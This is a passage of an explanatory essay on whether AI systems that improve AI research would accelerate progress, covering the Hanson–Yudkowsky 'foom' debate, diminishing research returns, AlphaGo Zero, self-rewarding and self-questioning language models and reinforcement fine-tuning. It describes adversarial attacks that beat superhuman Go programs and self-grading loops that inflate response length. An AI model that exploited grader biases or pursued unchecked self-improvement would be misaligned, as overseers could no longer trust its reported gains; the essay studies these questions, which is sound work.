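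For their own experiments, Niu and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from many points in training. In one test, the prompt contained a random string of tokens and later repeated the start of it, and the model had to continue the string. The models could do this, although they are very unlikely to have memorised random strings. But they did worse when the strings consisted of rarer tokens, whereas a general copying rule should work equally well for any token. Niu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm.

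Researchers also dispute how in-context learning works. Several have shown that a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, could carry out a form of gradient descent internally as it reads the examples in its prompt. Deutch and colleagues replied that the fact that a transformer can do this is poor evidence that training on text makes it do so. *Nested Learning* (2025) offers an account based on associative memory, meant to apply to any architecture.

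So ordinary text prediction produced a learning procedure that nobody wrote, which supports the view, though the procedure is uneven and depends on the statistics of its training text. But the examples have to fit in the prompt, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and the learning lasts only while they stay there. This is L0 on the scale from L0 to L3. What GPT-3 learns from a prompt also doesn't change how OpenAI trains the next model. Somebody has to transfer results from the inner loop to the outer one. The plan is for research agents to do this by writing training code, but in-context learning is not evidence that they will do it well.

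### Whether skill at tasks carries over

The view also requires that training on tasks make a model good at improving AI systems. This is plausible for coding agents. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that much of AI research reduces to software engineering. He imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, 800 of whom look for gains within the current approach while 200 investigate new approaches. Both groups spend much of their time writing code and running experiments, so an agent that codes well can do a large part of either job.

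Practicing Go or poetry would not make a program better at AI research. A general model has a better chance because it uses the same weights for every task, but its skills can be very uneven. GPT-3, for example, could usually remove symbols from a word but could not reverse a word's letters.

OpenAI, following the research group Epoch AI, divides research into deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. Practice at coding helps most directly with building code and datasets and with running experiments. By August 2026 OpenAI's researchers were delegating more of every kind of work to agents, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. This is only weak evidence that agents plan badly, because a plan takes few words and researchers may prefer to make their own. But Ball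 writes that models "often fall down altogether" at generating interesting hypotheses and research agendas.

One likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs a score. Code passes its tests or fails them, whereas a choice of research direction may take months to pay off, and by then much else has changed. Genewein and colleagues describe a general "evaluation problem" in which self-improvement may stall or degenerate unless feedback can grow as fast as the systems and still works once they surpass people. Models have made a lot of progress where good checks exist. For example, they have constructed a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. A computer can check such a proof line by line, but no comparable check exists for a research agenda.

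Genewein and colleagues also discuss an "abstraction barrier", their co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. They doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. This is a thought experiment, and much of AI research does not require a concept so fundamentally new.

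Favaro and Clark use the same point to answer the objection that choosing problems matters most. They write that ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If people still choose the direction and models do the rest, each researcher can direct far more work. Eth and Davidson similarly calculate that once AI handles 95% of research tasks, people can put twenty times as much effort into the other 5%.

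This supports a large speed-up, but not Favaro and Clark's claim that the acceleration would compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste. If setting the direction takes 5% of the work and stays at human speed, the whole process can run at most twenty times as fast, however good the models become at everything else. Favaro and Clark cite this limit, known as Amdahl's law, and report that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Progress can accelerate past the limit only if the human share of the work keeps shrinking, so the claim about compounding depends on their other reply, that research taste may be one more skill that models lack for a time and then learn.

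Their evidence on taste comes from 129 moments in real research sessions when an Anthropic researcher took a detour. Various Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. The selection favours the models, because Favaro and Clark chose moments when the researcher had made a mistake. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. A laboratory cannot tell in advance which decisions its researchers will get wrong, so it could not give the models only those decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either score, since both models faced the same test, but it covers only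 five months.

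## The view that better improvers bring ordinary, diminishing gains

Even if research taste turns out to be one more skill that models learn, and AI systems take over the work of improving AI, progress might not accelerate sharply. People have been improving their improvers for as long as they have made tools, and most of the gains have been modest.

Programmers compile new compilers with old ones, and engineers design each generation of chips on computers that use the previous one. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, doubted that anyone could lay out two billion transistors without using the chips that the new design would replace.

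Hanson opened the 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky by describing such loops. Tool A "aids" tool B if people use A to improve B. Sometimes A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the circle is short and its links are strong, its tools can improve together very quickly. Hanson called these episodes storms and thought they usually ran out fast. He counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He then imagined a company, UberTool, that would keep its tools to itself and use them to improve one another until it could dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan would work.

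### Engelbart's bootstrapping

Engelbart came closer to such a plan than anyone else Hanson knew of. In 1962 he proposed using computers to augment human intellect. In a single demonstration in San Francisco in 1968, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically productive, "even at the task of improving their tools".

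Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a big community of builders and users. He doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

Yudkowsky thought the gains were small because the tools could improve only part of the work. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, a hoped-for gain of 20% shrinks to 2%. The team also depended on outsiders for most of its progress. If a team makes only 1% of the advances it uses, a 50% gain in its own productivity speeds up its progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky made these numbers up as illustrations, and a single team's history isn't enough to show which explanation is right. Under either explanation, a loop that covers a small part of the work brings little gain, however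 good the tools are.

### Hanson's case from history

Hanson thought the same held for innovation in general. Most of its value comes from many small improvements, and even a large one, such as the computer, needs scores of others before it is much use. In a 2011 debate he compared intelligence to the quality of a city like New York, which comes from thousands of little things rather than any single one. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular design. If Hanson is right, a better improver is usually one more small innovation, and competitors soon copy it.

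Hanson also distrusted simple models of feedback. Anyone can build a model in which two things speed each other up, leave out everything else, and get growth that accelerates to infinity. In real economies dozens of factors speed each other up, but diminishing returns usually keep overall growth at a steady exponential rate.

Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's claim that changes at deeper levels matter most. If it were true, he reasoned, the largest accelerations in history should coincide with the arrival of natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He looked at five landmarks in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago, and found that perhaps two were changes of this deeper kind. In the human record, farming and industry seemed to have raised growth rates about as much as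 the arrival of humans had. Writing did appear at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

Yudkowsky replied that his theory was about how fast designs improve, which is hard to measure from fossils and population sizes. A new kind of wolf might hunt 20% better but need 10% more energy, so the better design would leave fewer wolves. This is a fair point about the data, but it also weakens his own use of history, as Hanson pointed out. If past changes to the improver did not produce the speed-ups we can observe, it is unclear why a future change should.

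However, Hanson said on Overcoming Bias in June 2008 that the innovations with the largest effects "by far" had been meta-innovations, which change how fast other innovations accumulate. The first farmers, for example, were not much better at feeding themselves than their parents, but they could improve faster. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), he estimated the growth rates that followed these changes. Under natural selection, the largest brains on Earth doubled in size about every 30 million years. Human culture brought an economy that doubled every 250,000 years. Farming cut that to about a thousand years, and industry cut it to fifteen. Hanson expects another jump within about 150 years, after which the economy would double in weeks or months.

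Yet sex, language, writing and electronic computing all look like improvements to the improver, and none of them visibly changed the growth rate when it appeared. So most such changes have no visible effect on the trend, and a very few raise growth sharply. Hanson thinks those few helped innovations spread, which is partly why he expects the gains from the next one to be widely shared. But the sample is tiny, and he identified these events by the jump in growth, so the list gives little help in deciding beforehand whether automated AI research belongs on it.

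A later forum post, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, scored predictions the two men had made in passing about developments before superintelligence. Hanson came out slightly ahead overall, though according to the post, a different weighting of topics could give a tie or a clear win for him.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The best measurements of diminishing returns come from economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple piece of accounting:

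growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

They define ideas as proportional improvements, so a steady flow of ideas produces steady exponential growth. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could sustain that growth indefinitely, and twice as many researchers would double the growth rate.

Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers, which gives the number of people the money could have hired. This method converts spending on laboratory equipment into an equivalent number of people. It also gives less weight to less able researchers, on the assumption that they earn less.

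Bloom and colleagues use computer chips as their main example. Since 1971, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, or grown by roughly 35% a year. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since growth stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. In their 2017 working paper, they tried several ways of deciding which firms' spending to count, and the fall across the industry ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold. They also found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and 41-fold for the American economy as a whole since the 1930s.

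Chips are a particularly good test because engineers use them to design better chips. Engineers in 2014 had vastly better computers than engineers in 1971, and any help from those computers should have raised research productivity. Productivity fell instead, and the industry needed 18 times the effort to keep growing at the same rate.

This doesn't mean that the engineers had become worse improvers. With their tools, the engineers of 2014 could presumably have improved the 1971 chip quickly, though nobody tested this. The figures combine the effects of a better improver and a harder problem, which a swap test would separate. They also depend on the unit of measurement. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 means about three million times as many transistors on a chip, so each researcher was adding far more transistors in 2014 than in 1971. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more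 accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

The result means that a self-improving system with constant research effort would probably make slower and slower percentage gains. To keep a steady pace, it would have to keep increasing its effort. For chips, the increase was fairly small. Effort rose 18-fold over 21 or 22 doublings, or about 14% from each doubling to the next.

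### Losses in the loop

Nathan Lambert makes a similar case about AI laboratories in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay on his site, Interconnects. He thinks models will become central to AI development, but that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. A takeoff would require each generation of models to bring a larger improvement than the last, without growing losses, and Lambert expects many losses.

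Agents do best when they have a single number to improve. Karpathy's autoresearch project, for example, lets agents run experiments to lower a model's loss, but a lower loss does not guarantee a model that people find more useful. Lambert estimates that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which researchers have to gain without damaging the model's other skills. He remembers the excitement about AutoML, the automatic search for model designs and settings, during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022, but AutoML never changed his job.

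Adding agents also helps less and less. Copies of one model tend to come up with the same ideas, and somebody has to find work for them. Lambert thinks that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, that only some people get more out of 30 or 40, and that few could think of 300 tasks a day. He expects models that manage other models to run into this problem soon.

Finally, people decide which projects get computing time and money. Lambert calls this friction small but says better models will never remove it. He doubts that companies will set aside billions of dollars' worth of hardware for models to run experiments on by themselves.

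Lambert also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that each step towards understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. As evidence, he quotes the claim that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patents are a crude count of ideas, and Bloom and colleagues' figures support the point better.

A reader of Interconnects asked Lambert whether the friction was fixed or "just today's bottleneck". The essay contains no measurements to answer this. The shortage of good tasks for agents seems temporary, since a model with better research taste could think of more, but competition for computing time seems likely to last. Lambert also doubted that automation would produce the discoveries behind new approaches to AI. The later fluid-flow proof weakens any general doubt about whether models can make discoveries, though less so where results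 are hard to check.

A system that rewrote its own learning algorithm might run into diminishing returns too. With deep learning, testing a change at full scale means training a new model, which costs anywhere from tens of millions to billions of dollars. Some problems also require a minimum amount of computation under any algorithm. For example, any program that sorts n items by comparing them in pairs needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as n log n. If much of intelligence consists of solving problems where this minimum is high, better algorithms will eventually stop helping. But nobody knows how far current methods are from those limits, so it is hard to predict when the gains would end.

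### Improving together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Meta researchers Weston and Foerster prefer to keep people involved in AI research. They want laboratories to train models specifically to do research with people, using benchmarks and training data for joint work like those already used for coding. They argue that past breakthroughs paired new data with a new method. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped set off the deep-learning boom, needed ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Researchers found such pairs only after many dead ends. Because people and models are good at different things, Weston and Foerster expect them to find the next pair sooner by working together, which would also give people more chances to steer.

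Weston and Foerster's position paper reports no experiments and does not predict diminishing returns. They still expect the process to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. They also expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, so their claim about speed can hold only for a time. Once people no longer contribute anything the models lack, waiting for them slows the work down, and the case for keeping them involved has to rest on safety.

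### Copying the researcher

Chip companies took 43 years to raise their research effort 18-fold, because they had to find, train and pay people. Engelbart's tools never produced another researcher like him. By contrast, a laboratory with an AI researcher could copy it as often as its hardware allowed, and run the copies faster as chips and software improved.

If AI software got harder to improve at the rate Bloom and colleagues found for chips, each halving of the computing power that a copy needs would take about 14% more research effort than the last, and would also let the same hardware run twice as many copies. The workforce would then grow much faster than the effort required. But software may get harder to improve much faster than chips did, and experiments also use hardware, so whether progress would accelerate depends on quantities that the chip data don't include.

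Hanson had already accepted much of this. In the 2011 debate he agreed that people can copy machine intelligence and speed it up, and that emulated human brains running twenty times as fast as ours would make the whole economy grow faster. He denied that one team would keep the advantage, because its competitors would have fast emulations too. Copying is therefore a good answer to anyone who expects AI research to continue at its historical pace, but it doesn't address Hanson's argument about sharing.

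It doesn't get rid of duplicated work either. Bloom and colleagues consider that researchers may duplicate each other's work, so that output grows with the number of researchers raised to a power below one. With a power of 3/4, which they use as a check on their results, a hundred times as many researchers do about 32 times as much, and with a power of 1/2 they do only ten times as much. Bloom and colleagues add that the effect could be stronger when the workforce doubles within a year than when it grows gradually, and copying a model can expand a workforce overnight. Duplication would be worse if copies think alike, as Lambert argues. Running one copy faster avoids the duplication, but that copy still has to wait for its experiments.

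A laboratory that copied its best researcher could grow without hiring less able ones. But hiring less able researchers is probably not why research productivity fell. Bloom and colleagues' method already gives lower-paid researchers less weight, and the fall for chips was still 18-fold.

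## How far a fixed learning rule carries a system

The value of a better improver depends partly on how much an unchanged one can achieve, since that is the baseline for comparison. In board games, an unchanged improver can achieve a great deal.

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program at IBM that tuned how it scored positions by playing against a copy of itself. It eventually played better than Samuel did. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used self-play for backgammon, and his program TD-Gammon came close to the level of the best human players.

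### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Samuel and Tesauro both gave their programs some hand-picked features of the position. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, learned Go without them. Go is a game in which two players surround territory on a 19-by-19 board. The program started from random weights and learned from the rules and from games against itself.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a training loop in which a neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability p for each move and a number v between −1 and 1 that forecasts the winner. A tree search then improves on the network's first choice by playing out 1,600 short continuations from the current position, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At each step, the search favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions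 so far, or that it has rarely tried. When a continuation reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates that position, and the search updates the average value of every move leading to it. The share of visits each move received gives a second set of probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p because they come from looking ahead.

The program picks moves from π for both sides. At the end of the game the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss

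l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the error in forecasting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search, and the third discourages large weights. The adjusted network guides the next round of searches, which find better moves, and those moves become the new targets.

The training loop can keep improving the network as long as searching ahead finds better moves than the network picks on its own. In AlphaGo Zero, search still found better moves at the end of training. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 75% of games.

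DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. In the first run, which used 64 graphics processors to update the network, the program overtook AlphaGo Lee in 36 hours. AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months, was the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The second run used a network twice as deep. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind then applied nearly the same method, under the name AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero's training times are short partly because 5,000 of Google's AI chips generated games at once.

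| Run | Games against itself | Training time | Result of a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
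| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero's first run |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that people had refined by hand for years. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two. In chess it examined only 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its strength came from a better choice of which positions to examine.

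AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier research had led people to expect. Each iteration added only a little, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero*, and the gains shrank over time. The first run went from random moves to beyond AlphaGo Lee's 3,739 points in a day and a half, whereas the 40-day run, with its bigger network, ended less than 1,500 points above AlphaGo Lee. As with the chess program that removes a constant share of its errors, a flattening curve doesn't mean the improver got worse.

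During each run, the loss, the search procedure, the network's layout and the schedule for shrinking the updates stayed as people had set them. The rules of Go determined the result of every game. People made changes between runs. Before the 40-day run, for example, DeepMind retuned the search settings using the network from the first run.

The network is harder to classify than the rest of the loop because it generates its own practice games. On Han and colleagues' accounting, it therefore belongs to φ as well as to θ, and the games improved as the network did. But the program produced games and learned from them in the same way on the fortieth day as on the first.

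Silver and colleagues also measured how much some of the human redesign improved play. They trained four networks on the same self-play games with the same loss. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a newer one, the residual network, added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the separate move and value networks into one added about 600 more. Together, these two human design decisions added nearly as many points as the whole gap between AlphaGo Lee and the finished AlphaGo Zero.

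### Odd strategies that beat superhuman programs

These ratings come from games against opponents trying to play good Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues instead trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo learns by self-play with tree search, much as AlphaZero does.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes a program that won 94 out of 100 games against a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo, after training with 8% of the computing power used to train that version. The program had learned to lure KataGo into passing too early, and to get it to build a circular group of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until the group was captured.

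More search did not stop the circular trick, which worked even when KataGo used up to ten million visits per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer and beat several superhuman programs. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the trick also works against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and others.

Beginners can learn to defend against the circular trick in a few minutes. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to help superhuman Go programs do the same, either by giving them extra practice or by removing the need for it.

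KataGo's developers had already tried one defence. From December 2022 they started some of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the attack. KataGo then stopped losing to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, using 8% of the compute used for the defence, and its win rate went from 0% back up to 92%. A different attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

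Tseng and colleagues next ran a nine-round arms race, in which they trained the defender against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the new defender. The final defender could beat every earlier attacker. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, still won 81% of its games when the defender was limited to a modest search. Longer searches made the defender harder to beat, so the arms race helped somewhat, but the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games when the defender used 65,536 visits per move.

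They also suspected that the type of network was to blame, since all the vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which process the board in small patches. So they built a Go program around a transformer, but it also lost to the circular trick.

That leaves self-play as a likely cause, though Tseng and colleagues have not shown this directly. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strengths and weaknesses is unlikely to reach the positions that both misplay. If self-play is the cause, more games under the same learning rule would make the program stronger in the positions it reaches but would not fix its weakness in the others. The defences changed the rule by adding new kinds of practice. They worked well against the attacks they covered but did not generalize to close variants, which a human player would hardly notice as different.

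### The 2017 dispute

A few days after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted it as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson about "foom", their word for a sudden takeoff. Hanson had expected an AI's abilities to come mostly from accumulated knowledge and from many specialized components built by many companies. AlphaGo Zero used none of what people had learned about Go over the centuries, and it played better as a result. It was also simpler than its predecessors, and a single laboratory had built it.

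Yudkowsky also thought the speed of progress in Go was significant. Within about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Most of his case for a takeoff had rested on AI that improves itself, but this very fast gain happened without self-improvement. He wrote that he would have lost money betting against it.

Hanson replied that the question was whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science has produced many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another. In his experience of software, people solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and managing that complexity is the hard part. He therefore thought one more tool, however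 good, was hardly evidence either way.

AlphaGo Zero's learning rule never changed, and its progress slowed as it got stronger, so it is not evidence that improvement compounds. The jump from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero did come from a better improver, but people designed that improver, so the jump can't show how well an AI would design one. AlphaGo Zero does support Yudkowsky's claim that a good design can quickly replace a lot of accumulated knowledge.

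Hanson had a point about breadth, since Go has exact rules and a computer can play it millions of times. AlphaZero's results in chess and shogi a few weeks later extended the finding only to similar games. Language models have since weakened his position more than AlphaZero did, because a fairly simple design produced skill at a very wide range of tasks. Yudkowsky later wrote that this had surprised even him, and that he could now imagine systems reaching human level or somewhat beyond without recursive self-improvement. If that is right, fast progress is weak evidence that a system is recursively improving itself.

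### Learning from one's own correct answers

Go supplies its own judge. For most things people ask of a language model, no rulebook declares a winner, so training needs a substitute.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, about ten worked examples. GPT-J then wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a large set with known answers. The researchers kept the attempts that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the resulting model to produce the next batch of attempts.

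In such a loop, the model learns nothing from questions it cannot solve, so improvement ends after a round in which it solves no new ones. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave GPT-J the correct answer as a hint when it failed, and had it write reasoning that led to that answer. They then trained the model on the reasoning as if it had needed no hint.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt. The basic loop raised this to 68.8%, and adding hints raised it to 72.5%. GPT-3, about thirty times larger and fine-tuned to give the answers directly, scored 73.0%. One round with hints raised GPT-J's accuracy at adding two-digit numbers from less than 1% to 32%. After 16 rounds, its overall accuracy at adding numbers of one to five digits was 89.5%.

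The system did less well on school maths problems, where its score rose from 3.1% to 10.1% over 36 rounds. By adding hints, people had in effect improved the learning rule, which raised the plateau by 3.7 points on the other test but only 0.6 points on school maths.

The loop also needs a model that can already get some answers right. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin improving this way even on arithmetic. The filter checks only the answer, so it lets through bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. In a test with five options, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues tried collecting more varied attempts, but these included more lucky answers, and the resulting models were worse.

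### Models that grade themselves

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a model's own grades in place of an answer key. Llama 2, a 70-billion-weight model from Meta, first learned from a few thousand human-written examples. It then wrote four responses to each new instruction and graded each one from 0 to 5 against a list of criteria. Training made the highest-graded response more likely and the lowest-graded one less likely, and the updated model wrote and graded the next batch.

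To measure progress, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare Llama 2's responses with those of a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 2 won 9.94% of the comparisons before any self-grading, 15.38% after one round of it and 20.44% after two. Its grading also improved. Given two responses that people had ranked, it agreed with their ranking 78.7% of the time at first, then 80.4%, then 81.7%.

So part of the improver got better during the run, even though people had fixed the loop around it in advance. Measuring how much the better grading contributed would require a swap test, in which the later grader teaches the earlier model. The results also call for caution because the responses more than doubled in length, and graders tend to prefer long ones. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, which led Yuan and colleagues to think the model was mainly learning to use what it already knew.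 They expected the improvement to level off in practice.

Later experiments support this. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reran the method on a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, and compared it with a version that also trains the model to grade better by having it evaluate its own grades. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) includes a self-grading run on a related model. The table gives the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

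| Training method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 26.93% | 30.38% | 34.87% | 35.49% |
| Meta-rewarding, which also trains the grader | 27.85% | 32.66% | 35.45% | 39.44% |
| Self-grading in *Bootstrapping Language Models* | 20.30% | 21.80% | 16.86% | – |

Self-rewarding gained only 0.6 points in its fourth round, while the version with the trained grader gained 4.0. This is consistent with the idea that grading quality had limited the model, but it is a single comparison, and the effect of further rounds is unknown. The third run got worse. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* calls such a drop a known challenge and suggests that it happens partly because every round used the same prompts.

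### Answers that a program can check

Reinforcement fine-tuning again uses an outside judge to score the model's answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the method famous in January 2025 with its model R1. To make a version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a model trained only to predict text and trained it further on problems, mainly in maths and coding, whose answers a program could check. The model's share of correct first attempts on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

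The model writes a group of answers to each problem. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and R1-Zero's answers could also get a small reward for using the required format. The update rule, GRPO, then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

This rule has the same gap as STaR. If every answer in a group is wrong, none of them beats the average and the model learns nothing from it. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, about 85% (0.99¹⁶) of 16-answer groups contain no correct answer. The model also learns nothing from problems it always solves. Only problems of middling difficulty are useful, and a model that keeps improving on a fixed set will gradually run out of them.

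### Questions that the model sets itself

An obvious remedy is to let the model write new problems as it improves. In Absolute Zero (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a model sets itself coding tasks and a Python interpreter checks its solutions. In R-Zero (Huang and colleagues, 2025), one copy of the model writes questions and another answers each of them several times. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) explains that R-Zero counts the most common answer as correct, without a check like the interpreter's.

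R-Zero eventually collapses, which *Questioning the Questions* (2026) attributes partly to invalid questions. The paper sampled 200 questions at random from each of five rounds and used a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge whether they made sense. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

R-Zero's filter probably made this worse. It keeps a question only if 30% to 80% of the answers agree, which is meant to select problems of medium difficulty. But answers also disagree when a question has no proper answer, and the share of invalid questions was higher after filtering.

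*Questioning the Questions* tested whether the bad questions did any harm by comparing training on the original questions with training on repaired versions. The two runs started out alike and then diverged. The model trained on repaired questions ended with an average of 49.91 on seven maths tests, compared with 46.54 for the model trained on the originals. Bad questions were therefore one cause of the decline, though perhaps not the only one.

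*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs* tries to prevent the drift by showing the question-writer a few human-written examples, taken from 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000. The loop therefore no longer runs only on its own output.

Not all such systems decline. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching for information, again using questions written by a model. Models of two sizes made most of their gains within about 50 training steps. They gained less in the second round and little or nothing after that. The models in *MM-Zero* (2026), which uses questions about generated images, kept improving. One rose from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual maths after three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising in round five, when it reached 56.6%.

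Five rounds are too few to tell whether MM-Zero avoids a plateau or just reaches it later. In both of the failures, R-Zero and the self-play experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, the model itself judged which answers were correct. That standard can drift as training goes on, unlike a Python interpreter or the rules of Go.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Even when the check is sound, researchers disagree about whether reinforcement fine-tuning teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before. It might only make the model produce on its first attempt a solution that it could already have found with enough attempts.

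Yue and colleagues tried to separate these in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance q of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has 100 problems. Before training, a model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving the other 20. Training raises its chance to 90% on 60 of the 80 but lowers it to zero on the rest.

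| Attempts per problem (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 54% |
| 10 | 52% | 60% |
| 100 | 80% | 60% |

The trained model looks almost seven times as good with one attempt, but the untrained model solves more problems with a hundred. Further training under the same rule could not recover the 20 lost problems, because the model no longer produces any right answers to them to reward.

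Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models and with several training algorithms. The trained models did better than the base models (the same models before reinforcement fine-tuning) when k was small, but worse when it was large. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's answers did add new patterns of reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit of what reinforcement fine-tuning can achieve.

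Luck can't fully explain the results at large k. A model with enough attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning, but the study also covered coding, where a program has to pass tests.

A better objection is that "more reliable" and "new" are hard to distinguish on long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task about once in 70,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed 60% of the time. Training has added no new kind of step, but in practice the model has gained a new ability. So the finding matters less for agents that work for hours than for models that answer a single maths question.

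Others replied that the training runs had been too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, logic puzzles, science and instruction-following. In *ProRL* (2025) they report that the trained model beat its base model over a wide range of k, including on some tasks where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains depended on how long they trained and how well the base model already did the task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go beyond the base model, using a curriculum, or planned progression of problems.

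The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. A fixed reward rule alone tends to make a model favor solutions it can already find. If the problems are more varied, or get harder at the right pace, the model can find partial successes to build on, as GPT-J did when it learned to add longer and longer numbers. But people chose the problems and the pace in these studies, so some of the progress came from people designing a better process for improving the model.

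### What more computing power buys

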